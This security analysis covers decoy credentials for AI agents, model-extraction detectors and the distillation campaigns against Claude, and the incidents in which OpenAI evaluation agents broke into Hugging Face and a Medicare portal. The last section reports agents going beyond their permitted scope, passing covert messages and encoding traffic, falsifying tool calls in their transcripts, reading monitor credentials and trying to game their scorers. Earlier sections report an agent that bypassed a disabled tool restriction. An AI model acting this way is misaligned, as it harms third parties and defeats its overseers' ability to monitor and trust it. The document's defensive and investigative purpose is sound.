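There is much less evidence on decoys that protect a company's own agents, and some of it is discouraging. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its prompt but fetched the debug page, used the decoy key it found there instead, and lost its access. In another, a legitimate agent saw the decoy and didn't use it. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but the first contradicts the assumption that only intruders use decoys.

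The type of decoy affects how often this happens. Some decoys alert when a program reads them, so a search indexer or backup job that reads everything will set them off. A decoy key that alerts only when someone tries to use it avoids most of these alarms. For decoy servers, Zeltser warns that a developer's own agent will connect in every session unless the developer disables the entry. Disabling it may not be enough, because Thinkst showed a coding agent that read the configuration file and contacted the decoy server through the command line, although the organisation had disabled MCP. That alert would be useful because the agent had bypassed a company restriction.

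Tracebit labels alerts according to whether the company has approved the AI agent involved, and configures approved agents to avoid decoys. This should reduce noise, but an attacker may have hijacked an approved agent, so analysts shouldn't dismiss its alerts. If the configuration names the decoys, an intruder who reads it learns what to avoid.

Before Grafana announced its decoys, several employees set them off while looking around. The security team asked them why and cleared the false alarms. Announcing the decoys reduces such accidents but can warn a dishonest employee. When an agent sets off a decoy, the team first has to find the person responsible for the agent, which is difficult if the record shows only a service account.

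Decoys can also outlast the people and projects they belonged to. An alert sent to a former employee or a closed Slack channel is useless, so the owner named in the token's description should be a team with someone on duty. Grafana Labs recommends setting off a few tokens after deployment to check that the alerts arrive. This test is worth repeating whenever the on-call system changes.

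## Model-extraction detectors: PRADA and the campaigns against Claude

Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it. A decoy key can't catch someone who does this through the public interface, because they only send questions and keep the answers, as any customer does. To detect extraction, the model's owner has to find a pattern across requests that look harmless individually.

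### What query records can show

An attacker copies a model's behaviour by collecting many of its answers and training another model to imitate them. This technique is called distillation, and developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own large models. It becomes extraction when the original model's owner hasn't given permission.

Recovering parameters, the numbers a model learned in training, is a different task. For very simple models an attacker can calculate them exactly. A logistic regression turns n inputs x into a probability p using n weights w and a constant b:

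ln(p / (1 − p)) = w · x + b

Each exact probability the model returns gives one equation, so n + 1 suitable queries are enough to find all n + 1 unknowns. A credit-scoring model with 20 inputs would take 21 queries, too few for most monitors to notice. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) attribute this method to Tramèr and colleagues and describe it as ineffective against deep neural networks, which include LLMs.

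An intruder can also steal the files that store the model's parameters, or weights. This requires no queries, so the model's query log will look normal. The evidence is in the storage system's access log and the record of outgoing traffic. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each fills 140 GB, and a company can set an alert for transfers that large.

### PRADA

Juuti and colleagues built their detector, PRADA, for image classifiers and tested it on one that read handwritten digits and one that read German traffic signs. They assumed that an attacker has only a few real images, sends those to the target model first, trains a rough copy on the answers, and then makes synthetic images by altering the earlier ones.

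PRADA keeps a separate record for each client. When an image arrives, the model assigns it to a class, such as the digit 7. PRADA then measures the distance from the new image to each stored image from that client in the same class, and records the smallest distance. To save memory, it stores the new image only if this distance isn't unusually small.

Once a client has more than 100 recorded distances, PRADA discards any that lie over three standard deviations from the mean. It then applies the Shapiro–Wilk test, which measures how closely a set of numbers fits a normal distribution (the bell curve):

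W = (Σ aᵢ x₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance, x̄ is the mean, and the aᵢ are constants calculated from the values expected in a normal sample. W lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means a poor fit to a normal distribution. PRADA flags the client if W falls below a threshold δ.

The test assumes that the distances between an honest client's images are close to normally distributed. Juuti and colleagues expected this because it holds for distances between random points in a bounded space. An attacker who alters each image by a fixed amount produces a spike at that distance, which lowers W.

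They tried two earlier attacks, one by Tramèr and colleagues and one by Papernot and colleagues, and two of their own, T-RND and COLOR. The table gives the number of queries each attacker had sent when PRADA raised the alarm:

| Model and threshold | Tramèr | Papernot | T-RND | COLOR | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, δ = 0.96 | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | not tested | 0.0% |
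| Traffic signs, δ = 0.87 | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 550 | 0.0% |
| Traffic signs, δ = 0.94 | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 | 0.1% |

Most alarms came soon after the attacker switched to synthetic images. In the Papernot attack on the digit model, for example, the attacker planned 1,600 queries, switched after 100 and was detected after 120. The Tramèr attack went undetected for longer because it began with about 5,000 random images.

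The false positive rates are harder to interpret. Juuti and colleagues simulated honest clients who each sent 6,000 images, and counted the share of 50-query blocks in which PRADA raised an alarm. A threshold of 0.90 on the traffic-sign model gave a rate of 0.6%. At that rate, if errors were independent, a client sending 6,000 images (120 blocks) would have a 51% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.994¹²⁰). The 0.1% in the last row also excludes arguably the most realistic test, in which a car sends repeated photos of the same sign as it approaches. At that row's threshold, the car set off many false alarms because its photos were too similar to one another.

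PRADA has little to detect when an attacker has many real images and never uses synthetic ones. *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on a later defence, reports that PRADA is insensitive to KnockoffNets, an attack that uses natural images. The attacker's job is even easier with text, because millions of real questions are available and a question written for extraction can be an ordinary sentence.

PRADA's other weakness is that it never compares one client with another. Juuti and colleagues estimated that an attacker with a single account would need to send at least three to ten times as many extra queries to hide the pattern, but they conceded that an attacker with enough accounts could divide the queries among them.

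### Anthropic's disclosure of February 2026

Eight years later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. According to Anthropic, the developers used proxy services, resellers that run large networks of accounts, and one such network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once.

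| Company | Exchanges | What it sought | Anthropic's evidence of who was responsible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions | request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
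| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, tool use | metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the total.

Anthropic described two kinds of signal, the first of which was in the text of the prompts. One example prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give complete and transparent reasoning. Any customer might write that, but it became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed. Such written reasoning is useful for training a reasoning model.

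The second kind linked the accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic also compared network addresses and technical details of the requests, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity on their own systems. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, a shift that thousands of unrelated customers would be unlikely to make together.

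In response, Anthropic built classifiers to detect extraction patterns and tools to find coordinated accounts. It shared technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. It also tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes attackers used most often to open fraudulent accounts. Anthropic didn't publish how its classifiers work or how often they make mistakes.

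### Why a limit per account says little

Sixteen million exchanges through 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account. An account running the 30-call agent task used earlier to estimate log sizes would reach that number after about 22 tasks, if an exchange is one request and its answer (Anthropic doesn't define the term). Moonshot's average was far higher, between 3,400 and 34,000, because it used only "hundreds" of accounts.

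Later disclosures give enough detail to calculate daily rates. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that in June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), described campaigns by seven Chinese developers and attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together.

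| Activity | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 | about 860 |
| Zhipu, June | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | about 280 |
| Alibaba, as reported in June | 28.8 million | over 25,000 | 45 | about 26 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarded customer requests | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | about 6 |

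These averages assume that every account was active throughout, and for Zhipu that the two ten-day periods Anthropic mentions are the same. Accounts that Anthropic banned early would have had higher daily rates while they were active. Even so, an office worker who gives an agent ten 30-call tasks a day makes 300 calls, more than the average account in any row except the first. A daily limit low enough to stop most of these campaigns would also stop that worker, and the attacker could get around the limit by opening more accounts.

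Moonshot's forwarding was especially hard to recognise. Anthropic reported that Moonshot silently sent its own customers' requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The accounts averaged 56 requests each over ten days, too few for PRADA to collect the 100 distances it needs before its first test. The requests also came from people with real problems, so their wording would look natural.

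Some extraction involves no unusual requests. Anthropic reported that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts from vendors who had collected them from people using Claude through other applications. Those people had asked their questions for their own reasons before the sale, so the wording would not show what the buyer later did with the answers.

### Linking accounts by what they ask

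Later detectors can examine traffic from more than one account. Like PRADA, the detector in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) examines many queries together, but it works on text. It converts queries to embeddings and compares a window of traffic, from one account, a group of accounts or the whole service, with a record of benign traffic.

The most thorough public test of this approach is *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), by an independent researcher. Khilar added simulated campaigns to real chatbot conversations from the public WildChat collection. Each campaign divided about 1,640 questions a week among 50 accounts, so that no account sent more than an ordinary user. Monitoring accounts one at a time caught at most about 1% of campaigns.

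Khilar's best detector builds a profile of the topics each account asks about and subtracts the average of recent traffic, leaving a vector that shows how the account differs from other users. It then compares every pair of accounts by cosine distance, the measure Vigil uses for prompts. It finds the group of accounts whose vectors point most strongly in the same direction and scores how concentrated that group's questions are. Cosine distance ignores vector length, which helps when a campaign mixes its questions with ordinary ones, as Anthropic said proxy networks do. The ordinary questions shorten each vector but leave its direction much the same.

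Khilar fixed the design and then tested it once on 17 weeks of conversations that had played no part in developing it:

| Traffic added to the week | Weeks with an alarm |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1.9% |
| Questions from a maths training set, 50 accounts | 100% |
| The same, half replaced by ordinary questions | 57% |
| Real users' questions, chosen to include more maths | 4% |
| Honest customers running a maths benchmark, 10 accounts | 100% |
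| Honest customers running a maths benchmark, 3 accounts | 34% |

As the last two rows show, the main problem is that the detector finds groups of accounts that have moved to the same topic, and customers testing a model do that too. Khilar gives a formula for the resulting limit. If an honest group whose questions look just like the campaign's appears in a share π of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in a share α of weeks, then no monitor that uses only the questions can catch the campaign in more than α/π of weeks. For example, if π is 10% and α is 1%, the limit is 10%.

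The test was also easier than detecting campaigns at a large provider, because the 50 accounts made up 14% to 50% of all accounts in each test. When Khilar reduced the share to 2.5% or less, no detector both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms low. In a service with 100,000 accounts, 50 would be 0.05%. Seventeen weeks is a small sample, so the true false-alarm rate could be well above 1.9%.

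When an earlier version of the detector raised an alarm, 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts. A provider can use a partial list like this as a starting point. When Khilar gave the newer detector 30% of a campaign's accounts, it found 96% to 100% of the full set, although he set the thresholds for this test with knowledge of the campaign.

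Evading detection also made the answers less useful to the attacker. Khilar trained a small model on 3,000 answers from each kind of campaign and measured the improvement in its score on school maths problems. The easily detected campaign raised the score by 10.4 percentage points, and the best campaign that escaped every detector raised it by 4.4. This is encouraging for defenders, but it comes from one very small model and one test of 400 problems. A company that forwards its own customers' requests, as Anthropic says Moonshot did, has plenty of natural questions and might evade detection without this loss.

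### Linking accounts by when they ask

Timing can link accounts whose questions have nothing in common. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) starts with the software that a campaign uses to distribute its work. Typically, a few programs called workers take turns using a much larger number of API keys, and each worker sends a request and waits for the answer. The provider can't see the workers, but it can see when each key is busy.

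Suppose eight workers share 40 keys and are always busy. Each key is busy a fifth of the time, but the number of busy keys is always eight. If the keys belonged to 40 independent customers who were each busy a fifth of the time, the number would usually vary between about 3 and 13. Khilar measures the difference with a ratio:

R = variance of the number of busy keys / sum of the variances of the individual keys

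For independent customers, the top and bottom are both 40 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 6.4, so R is 1. For the eight workers, the top is 0, so R is 0. Real workers pause between requests, which puts R between 0 and 1. The calculation needs only the start and end time of each request, which OpenTelemetry spans already record.

Khilar tested several such measures on a live system with 742 keys and on records from a commercial service with up to 3,069 accounts. Starting from a fifth of a group's accounts, Khilar used timing to rank the rest, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 1.00 within 20 minutes for several common ways of dividing up the work. At an AUROC of 0.92, a typical campaign account would rank below about 240 of 3,000 honest accounts, so an analyst would need other evidence before banning anyone.

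The method also can't distinguish a campaign from a company that spreads its work over several of its own keys. Khilar included such a company in the tests, and its timing looked exactly like a campaign's. He therefore proposes using timing to extend a list of accounts that another alarm has already identified.

Khilar suggests an experiment instead, in which the provider slows a suspicious group of accounts during randomly chosen periods and checks whether their work moves to other accounts. In simulations, this caught every campaign that moved its work, but it also flagged honest teams with backup accounts 82% to 98% of the time. Running it over twelve weekly periods takes a quarter of a year, and the provider would be deliberately giving worse service to customers who may have done nothing wrong.

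### Who was behind the accounts

Showing that accounts work together doesn't identify the organisation that controls them. Proxy services make identification harder because their accounts serve many customers. Anthropic reported that some accounts in Alibaba's pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The number of exchanges it attributes to each company therefore depends on how it sorted the requests within an account.

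Anthropic said in February that it had "high confidence" in its attributions. Metadata that leads to a named researcher is much stronger evidence than a shared network address. But Anthropic has published neither the metadata nor the request logs, so outsiders can't check the match or the totals. It has good reasons to withhold them, because they contain customers' data and would show attackers what to change. Outsiders also can't tell what share of the exchanges ended up in training data, or how much those exchanges improved the accused companies' models.

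Other organisations have made similar accusations. OpenAI accused DeepSeek in 2025, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026), and Khilar cites a Google report of a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China) in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

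The agencies' advisory supports Anthropic's account, though the agencies may have relied partly on the American companies' own records. The advisory's dates also don't fit as written. It dates DeepSeek's collection of data for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but it lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, as a source. Later versions of R1 and V3 might explain some of the discrepancy.

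Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September accusations, according to a Reuters report in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax appear not to have given a detailed public reply to the February accusations.

The fullest rebuttal came from Tian Feng, former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, another Chinese AI company. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quoted him three months before Anthropic accused SenseTime too. Tian called distillation a widely adopted technique and attributed the accusations to anxiety about losing technological dominance. Distillation is widely used, as Anthropic agrees, but that doesn't answer the charge of fraudulent accounts.

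Tian's suspicion about motives has some basis. Anthropic competes with these companies and has long supported limits on exporting advanced chips to China. In its February article, Anthropic argued that the campaigns strengthen the case for those limits. These interests are a reason to want independent evidence, but they are not grounds for thinking the logs are invented. Khilar, whose research depends on these reports, describes the named companies' conduct as alleged and makes no claim of his own about it.

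Whether "attack" is the right word depends on the conduct. Opening accounts with stolen cards and using other companies' stolen API keys, as Anthropic describes, is fraud whatever the purpose. Forwarding customers' private requests to a competitor without the customers' knowledge harms them. Paying for answers under one's own name and training a model on them violates the seller's terms but involves no break-in, and calling it an attack makes it sound like fraud or a betrayal of customers' privacy.

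### What Anthropic changed afterwards

By September, Anthropic had moved away from banning proxy accounts one at a time. When it banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind suspicious accounts so that it can act against all of them together. It can also require an identity check when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country.

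Anthropic also tries to make Claude's answers less useful for training. Customers see a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text. New API accounts using Claude Fable 5.1 also cannot change the earlier parts of a conversation that contains reasoning, because attackers had used such changes to get Claude to reveal its reasoning. These measures work without identifying the attacker, but they also affect honest customers. A developer trying to find out why an agent made a mistake sees only the summary.

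Khilar quotes a later post in which Anthropic said its classifiers often ban distillation accounts within two hours, with a false positive rate below 0.1%. Nobody outside Anthropic has verified either figure. If the rate applies to accounts, a service with a million honest customers could still wrongly ban up to 1,000 of them.

### A company that hosts its own model

Most companies with their own model have hundreds of customers, not millions, which makes some of the problem easier. Khilar's tests, with 50 campaign accounts among a few hundred, are closer to their situation than to Anthropic's. A small company can also call a customer. But its attacker may need only one account, so per-account usage limits and alerts are more useful here than they were against the campaigns on Claude.

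The company should keep these records for every request:

| Record | What it can reveal |
| --- | --- |
| Account, key, start time and end time | Keys that take turns |
| Input and output tokens | Sudden or sustained heavy use |
| Keyed hash of the system prompt | The same instructions sent from many accounts |
| Embedding of the question | Accounts that concentrate on the same narrow topic |
| Network address and keyed hash of the payment method | Accounts with the same owner or reseller |
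| Account's creation date and plan | New accounts that use their full allowance at once |

The last row follows the advice of the NSA, CISA and the FBI, who also recommend comparing what a subscriber pays for with what they use. Embeddings can reveal something about their source text, so they need the same protection as the prompts.

Alibaba's campaign added one fixed prompt to every request. A rule in Elastic's query language could find that kind of repetition across accounts, if the company stores the hash in a field of its own:

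```
FROM logs-llm-*
| WHERE @timestamp > NOW() - 7 days
| STATS accounts = COUNT_DISTINCT(user.id),
        calls = COUNT(*)
    BY app.system_prompt_hash
| WHERE accounts >= 10 AND calls >= 2000
| SORT calls DESC
```

Popular coding tools will probably cause the most false alarms, because every copy of a tool sends the same system prompt. The company can keep a list of known tools and exclude them, but the rule will then miss an attacker who uses one of them. The rule also misses prompts that vary, because changing a single character changes the hash. Finding those requires comparing embeddings, as Khilar's detector does.

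A campaign that grows slowly can defeat both these detectors and the token-use rule. In Khilar's tests, gradual growth during the calibration weeks cut his best detector's success rate from 98% to 32%. Comparing the current baseline with an old, unchanged copy should reveal that kind of drift.

These controls burden heavy users most. A research group running a benchmark, a startup generating test cases and a business using ten keys for one job can all look like a distillation campaign. The AI company can ask customers to register large evaluations in advance, and ask unregistered customers for an explanation before it slows or closes their accounts. It should also check whether the customer is a victim, because Anthropic found that proxy services often use API keys stolen from legitimate businesses. If the key was stolen, the right response is to replace it.

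NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected attackers. Juuti and colleagues similarly suggested that image classifiers could return the second or third most likely class. But a customer who is wrongly suspected may rely on the altered answers. For a model that reads traffic signs or medical images, a company should instead refuse the request openly, so that a wrongly blocked customer knows there is a problem and can complain.

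## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and Medicare: who noticed, and when

In two incidents in 2026, the intruders were AI agents that OpenAI itself was running, unlike in the earlier cases, where the intruder came from outside the company that ran the model. A large group of agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and an agent accessed an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

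Both incidents involved a detection delay, the time between the first access and someone realising what had happened, and a notification delay, the time that person's organisation then took to tell the victim. Better logs and alerts shorten the detection delay, but the notification delay depends on people deciding to contact the victim.

### The attack and the alerts

OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models with ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a given software flaw. It had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do, and ran the agents in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI says in its technical report of 26 August that 198 of the tasks have never been solved by any of its models. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and began leaving one another messages in an internal service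 for installing software.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and transcripts at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face.

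People or monitoring tools noticed something at least six times:

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What they noticed | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI | Agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | OpenAI's report doesn't say |
| 27 June | OpenAI's monitoring tool | A scan of the internal research network | Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue |
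| 5 July | OpenAI's monitoring systems | Trouble with the software service, which had stopped working | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| Probably 13 July | Hugging Face | Several security signals that fitted together | Hugging Face cut the agents off |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Unusual identity-related requests | OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs |
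| 20 July | Both companies | The same stolen credentials in both investigations | OpenAI concluded that its agents were the likely intruders |

### What Hugging Face caught first

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to the company's anomaly detection. A language model separates likely attacks from daily noise in the security telemetry, and a combination of several signals revealed the intrusion. The disclosure, published on Thursday 16 July, gives no time for the detection but says it happened "earlier this week", which points to Monday 13 July.

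According to OpenAI, the agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face machine at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Their last recorded action was at 14:14 on Monday, after Hugging Face's staff had cut network access. The agents had up to about 58 hours to act after the first extraction.

Hugging Face's tools had raised alarms during that time. The company published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several security layers, including the SIEM, produced signals, but the company did not raise their severity as it should have or connect them in time. So the company did catch the attack by correlating signals, as the first disclosure claimed, but it did so late.

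Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests weekend cover was part of the problem. Another useful change would be a SIEM rule that raises the severity when several different alerts involve the same machine or account.

### What OpenAI saw earlier

OpenAI had better chances to stop the agents, because the first three alerts came before the attack. On 27 June, its responders found that agents in an ExploitGym run were passing messages through the software service and using it to move around the network. On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

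OpenAI doesn't explain this advice, but the likely reason is that a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. Once the responders knew which test was responsible, they may have thought that explained the alert. If they had traced the scan to an outsider, they would have started an emergency response.

On 5 July, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the software service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, and the next day OpenAI reported the flaw to the service's developer. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance at that time, but its own responders had found agents exchanging messages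 eight days before the outage alert. The telemetry had worked, but the findings had not reached the people who could act on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's own credential store. Some were credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, and an intruder might have been able to use them to interfere with the tool. OpenAI doesn't report that any agent did so.

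### How the two companies found the connection

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. It also recognised the outside account and the name of OpenAI's software server from its investigation. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, reports that OpenAI realised from this exchange that the two incidents were one.

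Hugging Face may already have had the server name when OpenAI first called. If it did, and had shared the name on that call, OpenAI might have stopped its agents before they broke further into its own systems on 19 July. Two companies discussing an incident should therefore compare server names, account names and hashes of stolen keys at once, even if one of them appears to be only a worried customer.

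OpenAI told Hugging Face about the connection on 20 July and the public on 21 July. By then Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asked why the US was not charging OpenAI under its computer fraud law, and compared the case with the Morris Worm, which was also an experiment that escaped.

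### The victim's records

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents. According to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article by a company that monitors security threats, the records came from Hugging Face's own logs and from agent logs left on an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. By noze's count, 3,779 of the actions, about a fifth, took place on 9 July, two days before the agents first got data out of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's own logs probably contained little trace of those actions, which made the logs from the outside machine important.

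The logs were also hard to read because the agents had encoded much of their traffic. noze reports that a simple search found only 25% of the secrets the agents had taken, and that investigators found the rest after decoding the traffic. Replacing only the secrets found by the first search would have left the other three-quarters usable. Hugging Face started a broader replacement of its secrets as a precaution.

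Investigators used AI to work through the log in hours instead of days. They first tried commercial models through APIs, but the models' safety measures blocked their requests for containing real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines, which also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test such a model before an incident. Any model that reads attack logs should have no way to send data out or change anything.

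The logs were enough to narrow the estimate of the damage. Network records ruled out bulk copying of an internal database, and Hugging Face found no altered public models or software packages. It said the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets apparently connected with ExploitGym and a related benchmark. OpenAI's report adds that the agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's own private code repositories.

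Hugging Face could not tell from its records who was behind the attack. On 16 July it knew that the intruder was a system of AI agents, but not which model they used or who was running them.

### The operator's records

OpenAI had the agents' messages and their transcripts, which include each agent's actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it acts), so it had records that can show why an agent did something. The five datasets contained solutions to benchmark tasks, so the natural explanation from Hugging Face's side was that the agents were stealing the answers. OpenAI's report gives the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues reached a different conclusion from the agents' discussions. Many agents already believed their tasks were impossible, and they seemed to want information about the automated scorer so that they could fool it.

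| Question | Hugging Face's records | OpenAI's records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which systems did the agents reach? | Detailed, including network traffic | Detailed, from the agents' side |
| Who ran the agents? | Unknown until 20 July | Available, but OpenAI had not connected them with the breach |
| Why did they do it? | Only a guess from what they took | Written reasoning and messages |
| Could the agents alter the records? | Not examined by METR and Redwood | Yes, in some transcripts |

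The last row shows the risk of relying on the operator's records. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7%, contained a tool call that an agent had falsified, so that the transcript showed one action while the agent carried out another. Wijk and colleagues saw only small tests, and the preparation for them was visible in the transcripts, but they warn that more extensive falsification would have been harder to find. OpenAI's report says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. It doesn't explain how this fits with the 96 transcripts, though the two investigations may have used different logs. A record on another organisation's machine helps because the agent would have to break into that machine too before it could change the record.

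OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts agree on some points. For example, OpenAI's transcripts support Hugging Face's statement that the agents lost access on 13 July. A small third set of records comes from the company behind the SC Media article, which found two public repositories where agents had left files. Its monitoring tools retrieved 510 of 544 items, covering less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours.

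### How independent the findings are

Wijk and colleagues provide the strongest outside check on OpenAI's account, but they cover only the agents' behaviour. Their agreement with OpenAI ruled out assessing how well its safeguards worked, how extensive the damage was or how well it investigated. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication. They also had so much data to review that they had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

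OpenAI chose the dates Wijk and colleagues could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free access to OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. Wijk and colleagues also disclose that they considered how the report might affect other companies' willingness to invite investigators, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. Their first dataset was incomplete and, to its credit, OpenAI invited them back twice to fill the gaps.

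OpenAI says the security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings. Hugging Face also worked with outside forensic specialists. Both companies chose their own experts, so these checks are weaker than an investigation by an authority with the power to demand evidence.

OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is OpenAI's most important claim about detection, and it has no outside support. It is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about cheating. At the time, OpenAI was recording the agents' reasoning but focused its monitoring on staff use of coding agents, not on research runs like these.

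The report doesn't give the monitor's false positive rate. ExploitGym ran tens of thousands of agents. If it ran 20,000 and the monitor wrongly flagged one in 1,000, staff would get 20 false alarms from one evaluation. OpenAI also improved its searches for this behaviour with hindsight, which makes success on the same incident less surprising. An alert a day earlier would have helped only if someone had acted on it, which did not happen on 27 June.

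OpenAI makes similar claims about the safeguards on its public products. It says preliminary experiments show that a second model reviewing tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. Nobody outside the company appears to have repeated these experiments.

### What OpenAI plans to change

According to the reports, ordinary security monitoring produced the alerts that mattered. None says that a prompt-injection detector or a decoy revealed the agents. OpenAI now plans to add decoys to its research systems, which makes sense because the agents repeatedly tested the credentials they found. It also plans to add more sensors on individual machines and a tool that can stop an evaluation across the whole company.

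OpenAI's changes to escalation address the failures more directly. Its new monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are supposed to pause the work. OpenAI is also developing a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers.

Whether this rule would have stopped the run on 27 June depends on what counts as a false alarm, because the responders had found a real scan with a known cause. OpenAI should therefore classify activity outside a test's permitted scope as a true alarm, even when the test caused it. Its planned list of behaviours that require escalation could do this, since it will include unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get round boundaries.

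### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent accessed the Medicare portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. On 6 October it admitted that it had responded poorly.

The access was detected in August, between 44 and 74 days after it occurred, and notification followed 10 to 40 days after detection.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
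| --- | --- | --- |
| First access | 11 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI realised its agents were involved | 20 July | August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| OpenAI's detection delay | 9 days | 44 to 74 days |
| OpenAI's notification delay | less than a day | 10 to 40 days |

The nine-day figure favors OpenAI, because its agents had already used other people's Hugging Face credentials to create files on the platform on 26 May, 55 days before 20 July. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting this to the July attack, and its report gives no date on which it told Hugging Face about the May activity.

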